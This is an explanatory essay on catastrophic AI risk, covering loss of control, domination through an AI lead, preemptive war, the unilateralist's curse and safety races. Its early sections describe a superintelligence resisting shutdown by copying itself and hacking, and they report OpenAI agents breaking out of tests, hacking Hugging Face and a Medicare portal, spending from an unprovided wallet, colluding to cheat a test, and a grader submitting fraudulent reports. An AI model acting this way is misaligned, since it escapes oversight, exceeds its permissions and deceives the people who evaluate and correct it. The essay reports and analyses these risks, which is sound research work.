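*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why switching off a superintelligence might not work. Almost any goal is harder for a system to achieve once it has been shut down, so the system would have a reason to prevent this. It might spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It would not need to be conscious or hostile to do so. The paper repeats Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who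 floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam, without any malice towards ants.

Existing systems have completed the first of these steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face on a much larger scale than people first believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The research institute METR found that about 700 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the platform directly over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to try to get past a common test of hacking ability. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

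By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, bypassing the controls that had at first blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in its written reasoning. Another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it to finish a task. On 6 October an AI system that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

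The breach of an Australian government website is the best documented of the smaller cases, because the government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.
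- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review that covered billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and three months after the breach itself.

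OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept access. Australia's government now plans a dedicated AI regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

These incidents fall far short of catastrophe. The known damage consists of intrusions, copied data and an unauthorised payment. In the cases described here, the agents were pursuing tasks or tests that OpenAI had set them, and none is known to have made a copy of itself that OpenAI could not shut down. Also, as of February, AI models were too large for an attacker to embed in malware, and malware that instead calls an AI service over the internet stops working when the provider closes the account.

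The delays are more worrying than the damage. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach and another four to tell the victim. A system trying to establish itself elsewhere would have had all that time to do it. Nineteen incidents is a tiny number among billions of runs, but it includes only those OpenAI found and disclosed. OpenAI says it has since stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and testing, and has extended its monitoring.

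It is also unclear whether such behaviour would grow into anything worse. In a September essay that Forlini quotes, Bengio suggests that OpenAI's automated graders may have rewarded earlier, undetected cheating, which would make agents more likely to cheat again. But an agent that cheats to pass a test may have no aim beyond the test. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that capability is different from power, and that people can limit how much power they give an AI system. This is good advice for anyone deploying AI, but in these incidents the agents took access that nobody had given them.

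### One state, company or faction dominates the rest

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. The holder might be malicious, or might believe that its rule would be good for the world. The advantage would begin with AI good enough to do AI research. Each generation of systems would help build the next, and a lead of months would widen. The leader would then use its better AI to gain military or economic power before anyone caught up.

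Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, writes in the Perry World House volume that enthusiasts expect the winner to gain offensive military and cyber power that nobody could resist, defences that could stop a nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate other countries' politics. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison of the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs.

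A small group might start by taking over its own country. Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. The head of a government, an army or a leading AI project could replace those people with AI systems that are loyal, perhaps secretly, to one person, and eventually with robots and drones controlled by those systems. Such a coup would threaten the rest of the world if the country led in AI. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives. It is not known whether anyone could plant such an objective in a real system without being detected, and some researchers believe that ordinary security measures would prevent it.

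Fearon argues that no lead in AI, even one that brought enormous economic growth, would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival or take its territory. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. Fearon says such a war is now more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

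To escape this, the leader would have to either destroy all of its rival's weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming attack would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse them together, so even a very intelligent system could not give its leaders a reliable estimate of success. The defender could also add decoys and further isolate its command systems from outside networks. A perfect missile shield would be harder still, because attackers could use missiles that change course at random, or smuggle small bombs into the country as criminals smuggle drugs.

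Fearon's argument against rapid conquest of the United States, China or Russia is strong, but it has gaps. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI would make conventional forces more effective against the others. The country leading in AI might therefore dominate many countries without defeating its main rivals. Nuclear weapons also don't protect a country from a coup by its own leaders. Finally, Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, which he considers fanciful.

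Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing how superintelligence might defeat a nuclear deterrent could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon replies that if we can credit AI with any power that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no way to plan for them. His argument is convincing for AI systems somewhat better than today's, because people can still reason about their limits. It is much less certain for a system as far beyond people as people are beyond gorillas.

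Slow adoption could also prevent one actor from dominating. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. They expect AI to change the economy only as fast as organisations can change. Fearon makes a similar point about weapons. Even if an AI system produced a brilliant plan for a drone swarm, a country would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details and train its forces.

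By February 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, a faster uptake than the personal computer had. But rebuilding an army is much harder than asking a chatbot for help. A lead in AI would be decisive only if the leader could turn it into power before others copied the technology. A lead of only months, like the closed models' lead over GLM-5.3 in cyber abilities, would be too short if it took years to exploit. Domination would require AI research to accelerate so much that followers fell further behind, or a form of power that needs little new hardware, such as cyberattack.

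### A rival strikes first

A country might attack a rival's data centres with malware or missiles if it feared that AI was about to give the rival a decisive advantage. If the rival retaliated, the fighting might escalate to nuclear war, which would harm even countries that took no part in it. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could ruin harvests and starve more than 5 billion people. A war involving China might produce less smoke because China's arsenal is smaller.

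The feared advantage could lead to war even if it isn't real. Mueller says leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than its actual rate of progress. War would require both a motive for attack and a failure of deterrence, in which leaders decided that force was worth the risk. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons would therefore reduce the danger only if leaders accepted it. If he is right but they don't believe him, a country might fight a nuclear war to prevent a conquest that was never possible.

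There is some evidence for such beliefs. In September 2026 President Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party lost power or China ceased to be a great power. In the past, states have started wars because they feared a rival's growing strength, and the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba.

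Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, argues in the Perry World House volume that AI rivals would have less time to work out a stable relationship than the Cold War superpowers had. They took years to develop theories of deterrence, direct lines of communication and regular talks between their militaries, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Brundage also describes a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In such a war, automated systems on both sides would react to one another and cause great damage before any leader understood what was happening, even if neither side had decided to strike first.

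Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a country would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not stop the programme, and China and the United States would each be attacking a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. Mueller adds that China might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case it would prefer spying to bombing. China might also doubt that the US government could control what an American laboratory had built.

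These reasons would be weaker if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They would also matter less during a crisis that began over something else. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a tense confrontation in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a confrontation, because China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. The fear resembles what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look like threats to another.

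### How the four compare

The table separates biological attacks from attacks on software because they spread at different speeds and need different defences. The times are rough judgements based on past pandemics, software failures and the arguments above.

| Scenario | Fewest actors needed | How fast the harm could spread | Whether others could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | A small group, perhaps one trained person | Weeks to months | Best chance is before release; afterwards they could slow it and treat the sick |
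| Attack on shared software | One group | Hours | Hard to prevent every attack, but most victims could recover within days or weeks |
| Loss of control | One developer | Hours to weeks, if the system could copy itself | Yes with today's systems, once somebody notices; perhaps not with superintelligence |
| Domination through an AI lead | One state, or a faction that controls it | Months to years | Nuclear-armed rivals probably could; most other countries would need allies |
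| Strike by a fearful rival | One government, or a few of its leaders | Minutes to days after the war turns nuclear | Almost entirely up to the two governments |

Slower harms can be worse than fast ones. An attack on shared software could reach dozens of countries in an afternoon, but engineers can restore computers from backups. A pandemic would take longer to spread, but the deaths it caused would be irreversible. A bid for domination would move slowly enough for rivals to respond, and their response could lead to war.

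The scenarios also differ in how many actors could start them. An agreement among a few states could bind nearly every developer that might lose control of a frontier system, and nearly every government that might seek domination or start a war to prevent another government from achieving it. The agreement could restrain terrorist groups only indirectly, by limiting what developers release, making them guard their models better and controlling who can buy weapons materials.

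## How a well-meaning actor can do the harm

An actor can do widespread harm while trying to do good. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia, which had almost none in the wild. He reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but only one had to think it was a good idea for the harm to happen.

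*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors decides for all of them. The curse arises when each actor could take a step alone and relies on its own judgement of whether the step would serve the common good. A harmful step will then be taken if just one actor overestimates its value by enough, even if all the others hold back. This can happen without any actor being selfish or biased towards action.

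### The arithmetic

V is the true value of the step, and is negative if the step is harmful. None of the N actors knows V. Each has an estimate equal to V plus a random error d, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that d is at most x.

An actor wrongly takes a harmful step when V + d is above zero, which means that d is larger than −V. The chance of this, p, is 1 − F(−V). By the earlier formula for independent actors, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that at least one of the N makes this honest mistake is

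P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and V is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor would go wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes wrong is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 79% with nine. As N grows, P approaches certainty, unless errors have a maximum size and even the largest error would not make the step look beneficial.

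Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When several oil companies bid for the same tract, each has its own estimate of how much oil is there. Even if the average estimate is right, the highest is probably too high, and the company that made it tends to win and overpay. A sensible bidder therefore offers less than its estimate would justify, because winning would suggest that the estimate was too high.

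An actor facing the unilateralist's curse can make the same kind of allowance. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate of a step's value should be before the actor takes it, assuming that the true values of possible steps also follow a standard normal distribution. A lone actor should act on any estimate above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

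The threshold rises because an actor's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so the actor should estimate the step's value assuming that all the others judged it less favourably. With two actors, an estimate of 0.54 on its own suggests a true value of 0.27, because on average half of a favourable estimate is error. If the other actor's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero. Three actors holding back is stronger evidence against the step than one holding back, so a fourth needs a more favourable estimate to outweigh it.

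### Releasing weights, publishing findings and deploying doubtful systems

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), nobody can recall all the copies or make sure that they receive safety updates, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that later improvements can make a model more capable than it appeared in tests before release. The developer may therefore have judged a weaker system than the one people end up using.

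Well-meaning developers can disagree about whether a release would do good. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. A well-funded attacker might steal it or use a foreign substitute, while a small hospital's security team has to wait. Commey's model compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and each is best under some assumptions. The Hugging Face break-in shows one benefit of openness. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial models refused to help because the material looked like part of an attack, so the staff ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Two developers could weigh such evidence carefully and reach opposite conclusions, and the one in favour of release would decide the outcome for both.

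Scientists face the same problem when deciding whether to share dangerous findings. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormously powerful explosion. He assumed that others were making the same discovery, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat, though Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak.

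A current example is the possible release of AI systems that developers are unsure they can control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models entirely. If informed people inside the two companies disagree this much, the companies' leaders could easily disagree too, and one company holding back would not stop the other from releasing its model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, so the decision that matters may come as early as training. Staff also fear that executives will put profit first, but the unilateralist's curse would remain even if every executive meant well.

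Developers' errors are probably not independent, since they read the same research and run similar tests. If four actors made identical errors, they would go wrong 16% of the time, as often as a single actor. If the correlation between any two actors' errors were one half, the figure would be about 37%, compared with 50% for independent errors. But correlation makes consultation less useful, because developers who all rely on a test that misses some danger can't correct one another. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also considers bias. Shared optimism would make even a single actor dangerous, but if the actors were all too pessimistic, the curse might usefully offset their bias.

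Mistakes do less harm when somebody can undo them. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't undo what users have already done with it. Releasing a model in stages gives some of the same protection. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model, according to Commey, whereas Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 after 11 days. The unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible steps but does not disappear. The harm may happen before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may waste effort doing and undoing the same thing.

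### When any one party can block a good step

The curse also works in reverse. When a good step needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic actor decides for all, and the formula is the same with the sign of V changed. If the step is worth +1 and five actors each have a veto, at least one will wrongly block it 58% of the time. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members with a veto. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest differences about what would be best for the world.

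Treaties that need unanimity are even more exposed, because they usually have more parties. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128, and any of them can prevent a decision. A single well-meaning party would misjudge a clearly good proposal, worth +3, only about once in 740 times, but the chance that at least one of the 128 would block it is still 16%.

In November 2026 more than 100 states were pushing for a new law on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the convention's members could not open treaty negotiations because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report. They agreed instead to work by consensus on an instrument of uncertain legal status. Russia more likely refused out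 of national interest than by honest error. But judging by the arithmetic, unanimity among so many states would probably be fragile even if every government meant well.

AI rules could therefore fail in opposite ways. If any developer may release a system, the most optimistic one decides whether it is released, while the most reluctant state can block rules that every state has to approve. A treaty can avoid a veto by taking effect only among the states that join, but the most optimistic developer may be based in a state that stays out.

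### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that an actor in this situation reduce its likelihood of "unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" until the group as a whole is no longer biased. They describe three ways to do this, which they call models.

In collective deliberation, the actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is the obvious place to start, but they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after hearing everything. When a finding is dangerous, the dispute may be about whether to share the evidence at all.

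Under meta-rationality, each actor allows for its own fallibility, for instance by using the higher thresholds described above. The actors don't need to communicate, but each has to estimate how many others there are and how reliable everyone's judgement is, and few real decisions involve values as precise as 0.54.

Under moral deference, actors keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or let each member act only if it believes a majority would vote in favour. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar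 in February 1975, where participants agreed on safety guidelines.

The table shows how such rules would perform with five actors and independent, normally distributed errors. The harmful step is worth −1 and the good one +1.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful step happens | Chance that the good step happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on a favourable estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Anyone may act, but only on an estimate above 1.13, the best threshold for five | 8% | 95% |
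| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting does well because it follows the middle estimate, so one wild error has no effect. But it is hard to decide who should vote. If only actors capable of taking the step can vote, the result will favour optimists, because those who thought the technology too dangerous may never have built it. Most of the people who would bear the consequences would also have no say. A state that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to take part.

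### Objections to the curse

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, however many competitors are making similar choices, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, a market economy benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people expect to fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas, and with new technologies. In 2016 he said that future AI, though not the AI of the time, would combine all three. Governments have since begun to regulate AI, but after a model's weights are published, there is no later stage, as there is in drug testing, at which somebody can still stop the product.

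A more fundamental objection is that people who defy the majority have done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the examples of Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and the desire to fit in already hold people back, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done net harm if everyone had followed it throughout history. In their 2013 version, they also admit that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

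"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone, such as Tubman and Semmelweis, better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Both cases also differ from a developer releasing a dangerous AI model. Tubman's opponents were defending slavery, so a model of well-meaning actors who share aims but disagree about the facts doesn't apply. Semmelweis's proposal was easy to test in one hospital and easy to abandon if it failed. History is also a poor guide to the worst mistakes, because nobody would be left to record one that destroyed civilisation.

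Conformity among the powerful poses a further danger. The 2013 paper gives the example of a mafia cartel, which is easier to break if each boss leaves whenever he thinks best. A few AI companies that deferred to one another might likewise become better at protecting their common interests, and employees who deferred to their colleagues might never expose wrongdoing.

Bostrom and colleagues agree that perfectly rational actors would allow for the unilateralist's curse without being told, but such actors can still do much worse than if they could communicate. Suppose that 15 laboratories could each publish the same finding, which is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, with the same amount at stake either way. Each receives a private signal about which it is, and the signal is right 75% of the time. If every laboratory with a favourable signal publishes, a harmful finding is published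 99% of the time. If they can't communicate, their best common policy is for each laboratory with a favourable signal to publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful finding is then published 43% of the time, and a beneficial one goes unpublished 18% of the time. If they could vote on their signals, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Real actors often fall short of even that policy. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, review experiments in which the winner's curse persisted despite high stakes and moderate experience, and faded only among extremely experienced bidders. Construction managers who bid for contracts at work did no better than students. However, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) found that oil companies bidding for American offshore tracts did appear to allow for the curse. Those companies bid repeatedly and could find out how much oil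 each tract held. A developer deciding whether to release an unprecedented system has had no such practice, and a single mistake could do unacceptable harm.

The curse is therefore a strong argument against letting each developer decide alone whether to take an irreversible step that could harm the whole world, but a weak one against unconventional action in general. A national regulator could provide an outside check on developers in its own country. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that if every country defers only to its own laws, the same problem arises between governments, and the one with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

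## How competition weakens safety work

A developer that judges its own system correctly may still cut corners on safety because it fears losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance that its AI causes a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team.

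A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. The loss e is called "enmity". At e = 0, the team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without losing. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The second team therefore compares two payoffs:

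- If it stays behind, the leader wins and avoids disaster with probability s, so the second team expects (1 − e)s.
- If it overtakes, it wins with a safety level just under s − D, so it expects just under s − D.

Staying behind is at least as good when (1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e if its lead is smaller than e, and complete safety otherwise.

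With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader can't simply choose to be more careful, because the second team would then gain by overtaking it. At an enmity of 0.5, if the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could expect a payoff of almost 0.4 from overtaking, compared with 0.3 from staying behind.

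The leader's safety level can be at most D/e. It would choose less if it feared that the second team was about to abandon all precautions, because it could then stay ahead only by lowering its own safety to D. Disaster would then be 80% likely even at an enmity of 0.5. This is the race to the bottom described in the AI Safety Fundamentals argument.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table applies their formulas to a race in which capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the gap between two teams can be up to twice the advantage from dropping all precautions.

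| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities can't tell whether the race is close, so they all choose the same moderate level of safety. A leader that can see a rival just behind it has a strong reason to reduce its safety precautions. Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the top two are more likely to be close together. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that had no need to take risks.

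Reducing enmity makes the race safer in every version of the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how a promise to share the profits could reduce it. Suppose every company pledges to give away half of any enormous profits, and considers money going to good causes 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to 0.625, and with a lead of 0.2 the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 68%. But the companies would have to trust the winner to pay, and a company with such a powerful system might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

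### When is it worth regulating a race?

Armstrong and colleagues treat speed only as a way to beat rivals, but getting technology earlier is also valuable in itself. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this benefit. In its model, an unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback that destroys everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has done best. When the final prize is much larger than the rewards along the way, the model has three zones.

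If every developer is unsafe, prizes arrive s times as fast, but developers keep them only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being unsafe when s(1 − p) is greater than 1, or p < 1 − 1/s. An individual developer has a further reason to be unsafe. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half on average against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half on average against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If safe and unsafe rivals are equally common, an unsafe developer wins three times as much as a safe one, before accounting for speed and setbacks. Unsafe development therefore spreads as long as 3s(1 − p) is greater than 1, or p < 1 − 1/(3s).

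For developers who can go 50% faster by ignoring safety, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Chance of a setback | What developers do | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety, and gain as a group | Harmful, because it delays the benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore safety, and lose as a group | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Take care without being told | None |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know how long the race will last and how large the risk is before they act. This is sensible advice for ordinary products, but their model measures welfare only by the developers' own payoffs. If a setback also harmed billions of people who had no share in the prize, a 30% chance of a setback would be worth preventing. For the worldwide risks in the previous sections, regulation would therefore do harm under a far narrower range of conditions.

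### Why developers hurry

Developers might go too fast because they are impatient, because other people carry most of the risk, or because they want to beat their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these reasons. Its model follows three laboratories from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. In the main scenario, racing laboratories put half of their compute into making AI more capable and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

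Gan measures danger as a monthly hazard that adds up over time. A total of 0.12, for example, means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing laboratory would accept another month's delay only if it reduced the total by at least 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this, the risk externality for 0.005, and the contest with rivals for 0.075. Under the common rule, a reduction of only 0.0025 would justify the delay, because the laboratories would count all of the risk and have no contest to win.

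The contest is slightly less dominant than these figures suggest. Each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the risk it adds (the externality), which makes every other reason to hurry three times as powerful. If a government removed the contest but not the externality, it would close 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If it removed the externality first, then removing the contest would close only a further 39%. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the figures are 69% and 20%.

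These results are illustrative, because Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model is more useful for comparing policies. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the laboratories would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising the share spent on research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety spending and a common speed limit, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, to make the race somewhat safer without slowing it.

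The model also implies, unexpectedly, that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that laboratories actually publish late and incompletely, and that publication also helps foreign rivals. It would also help malicious actors, whom the model leaves out.

### When rivals can see and answer each other

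*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. The risk of disaster, which would end both companies' profits, rises as the leading company's AI gets further ahead of safety research. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

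If both companies race when they could have kept pace with safety research, each advances faster by 1 − g, and profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α. These two quantities are the thresholds for the hazard of racing, averaged in a suitable way:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a shared slowdown, because racing pays even if both do it.
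- Between the thresholds, either racing or a shared slowdown can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, a shared slowdown can last but permanent racing can't, because it is worth slowing down even against a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, for example, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9 and a company with a small lead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Even that loss is enough to keep both companies racing if neither expects the other to slow down, although both would earn more if they slowed down together.

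Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. If companies doing safety research advance at half of full speed, one that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival could respond. In the middle range of risk, a shared slowdown therefore lasts only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay.

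Armstrong and colleagues found that more information meant more danger, but in their model a team can only react to a close rival by cutting corners, because it has no later chance to reward the rival for being careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities reduces competition between states that learn they are far apart and increases it between those that learn they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. For companies trying to slow down together, seeing whether a rival has sped up therefore matters more than knowing exactly how capable it is.

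Even this kind of visibility can have drawbacks. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops developing can't start again, and each suspects the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both continue until disaster is certain. With moderate trust, detecting a stop sooner may at first make matters worse, because each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only once detection is faster still.

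### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company competing against one other person. In every round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned a little each round:

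| Own choice | Earnings if the rival is safe | Earnings if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

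From the second round onwards, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups but found almost none. They had also measured participants' willingness to gamble beforehand, but it did not predict how they played.

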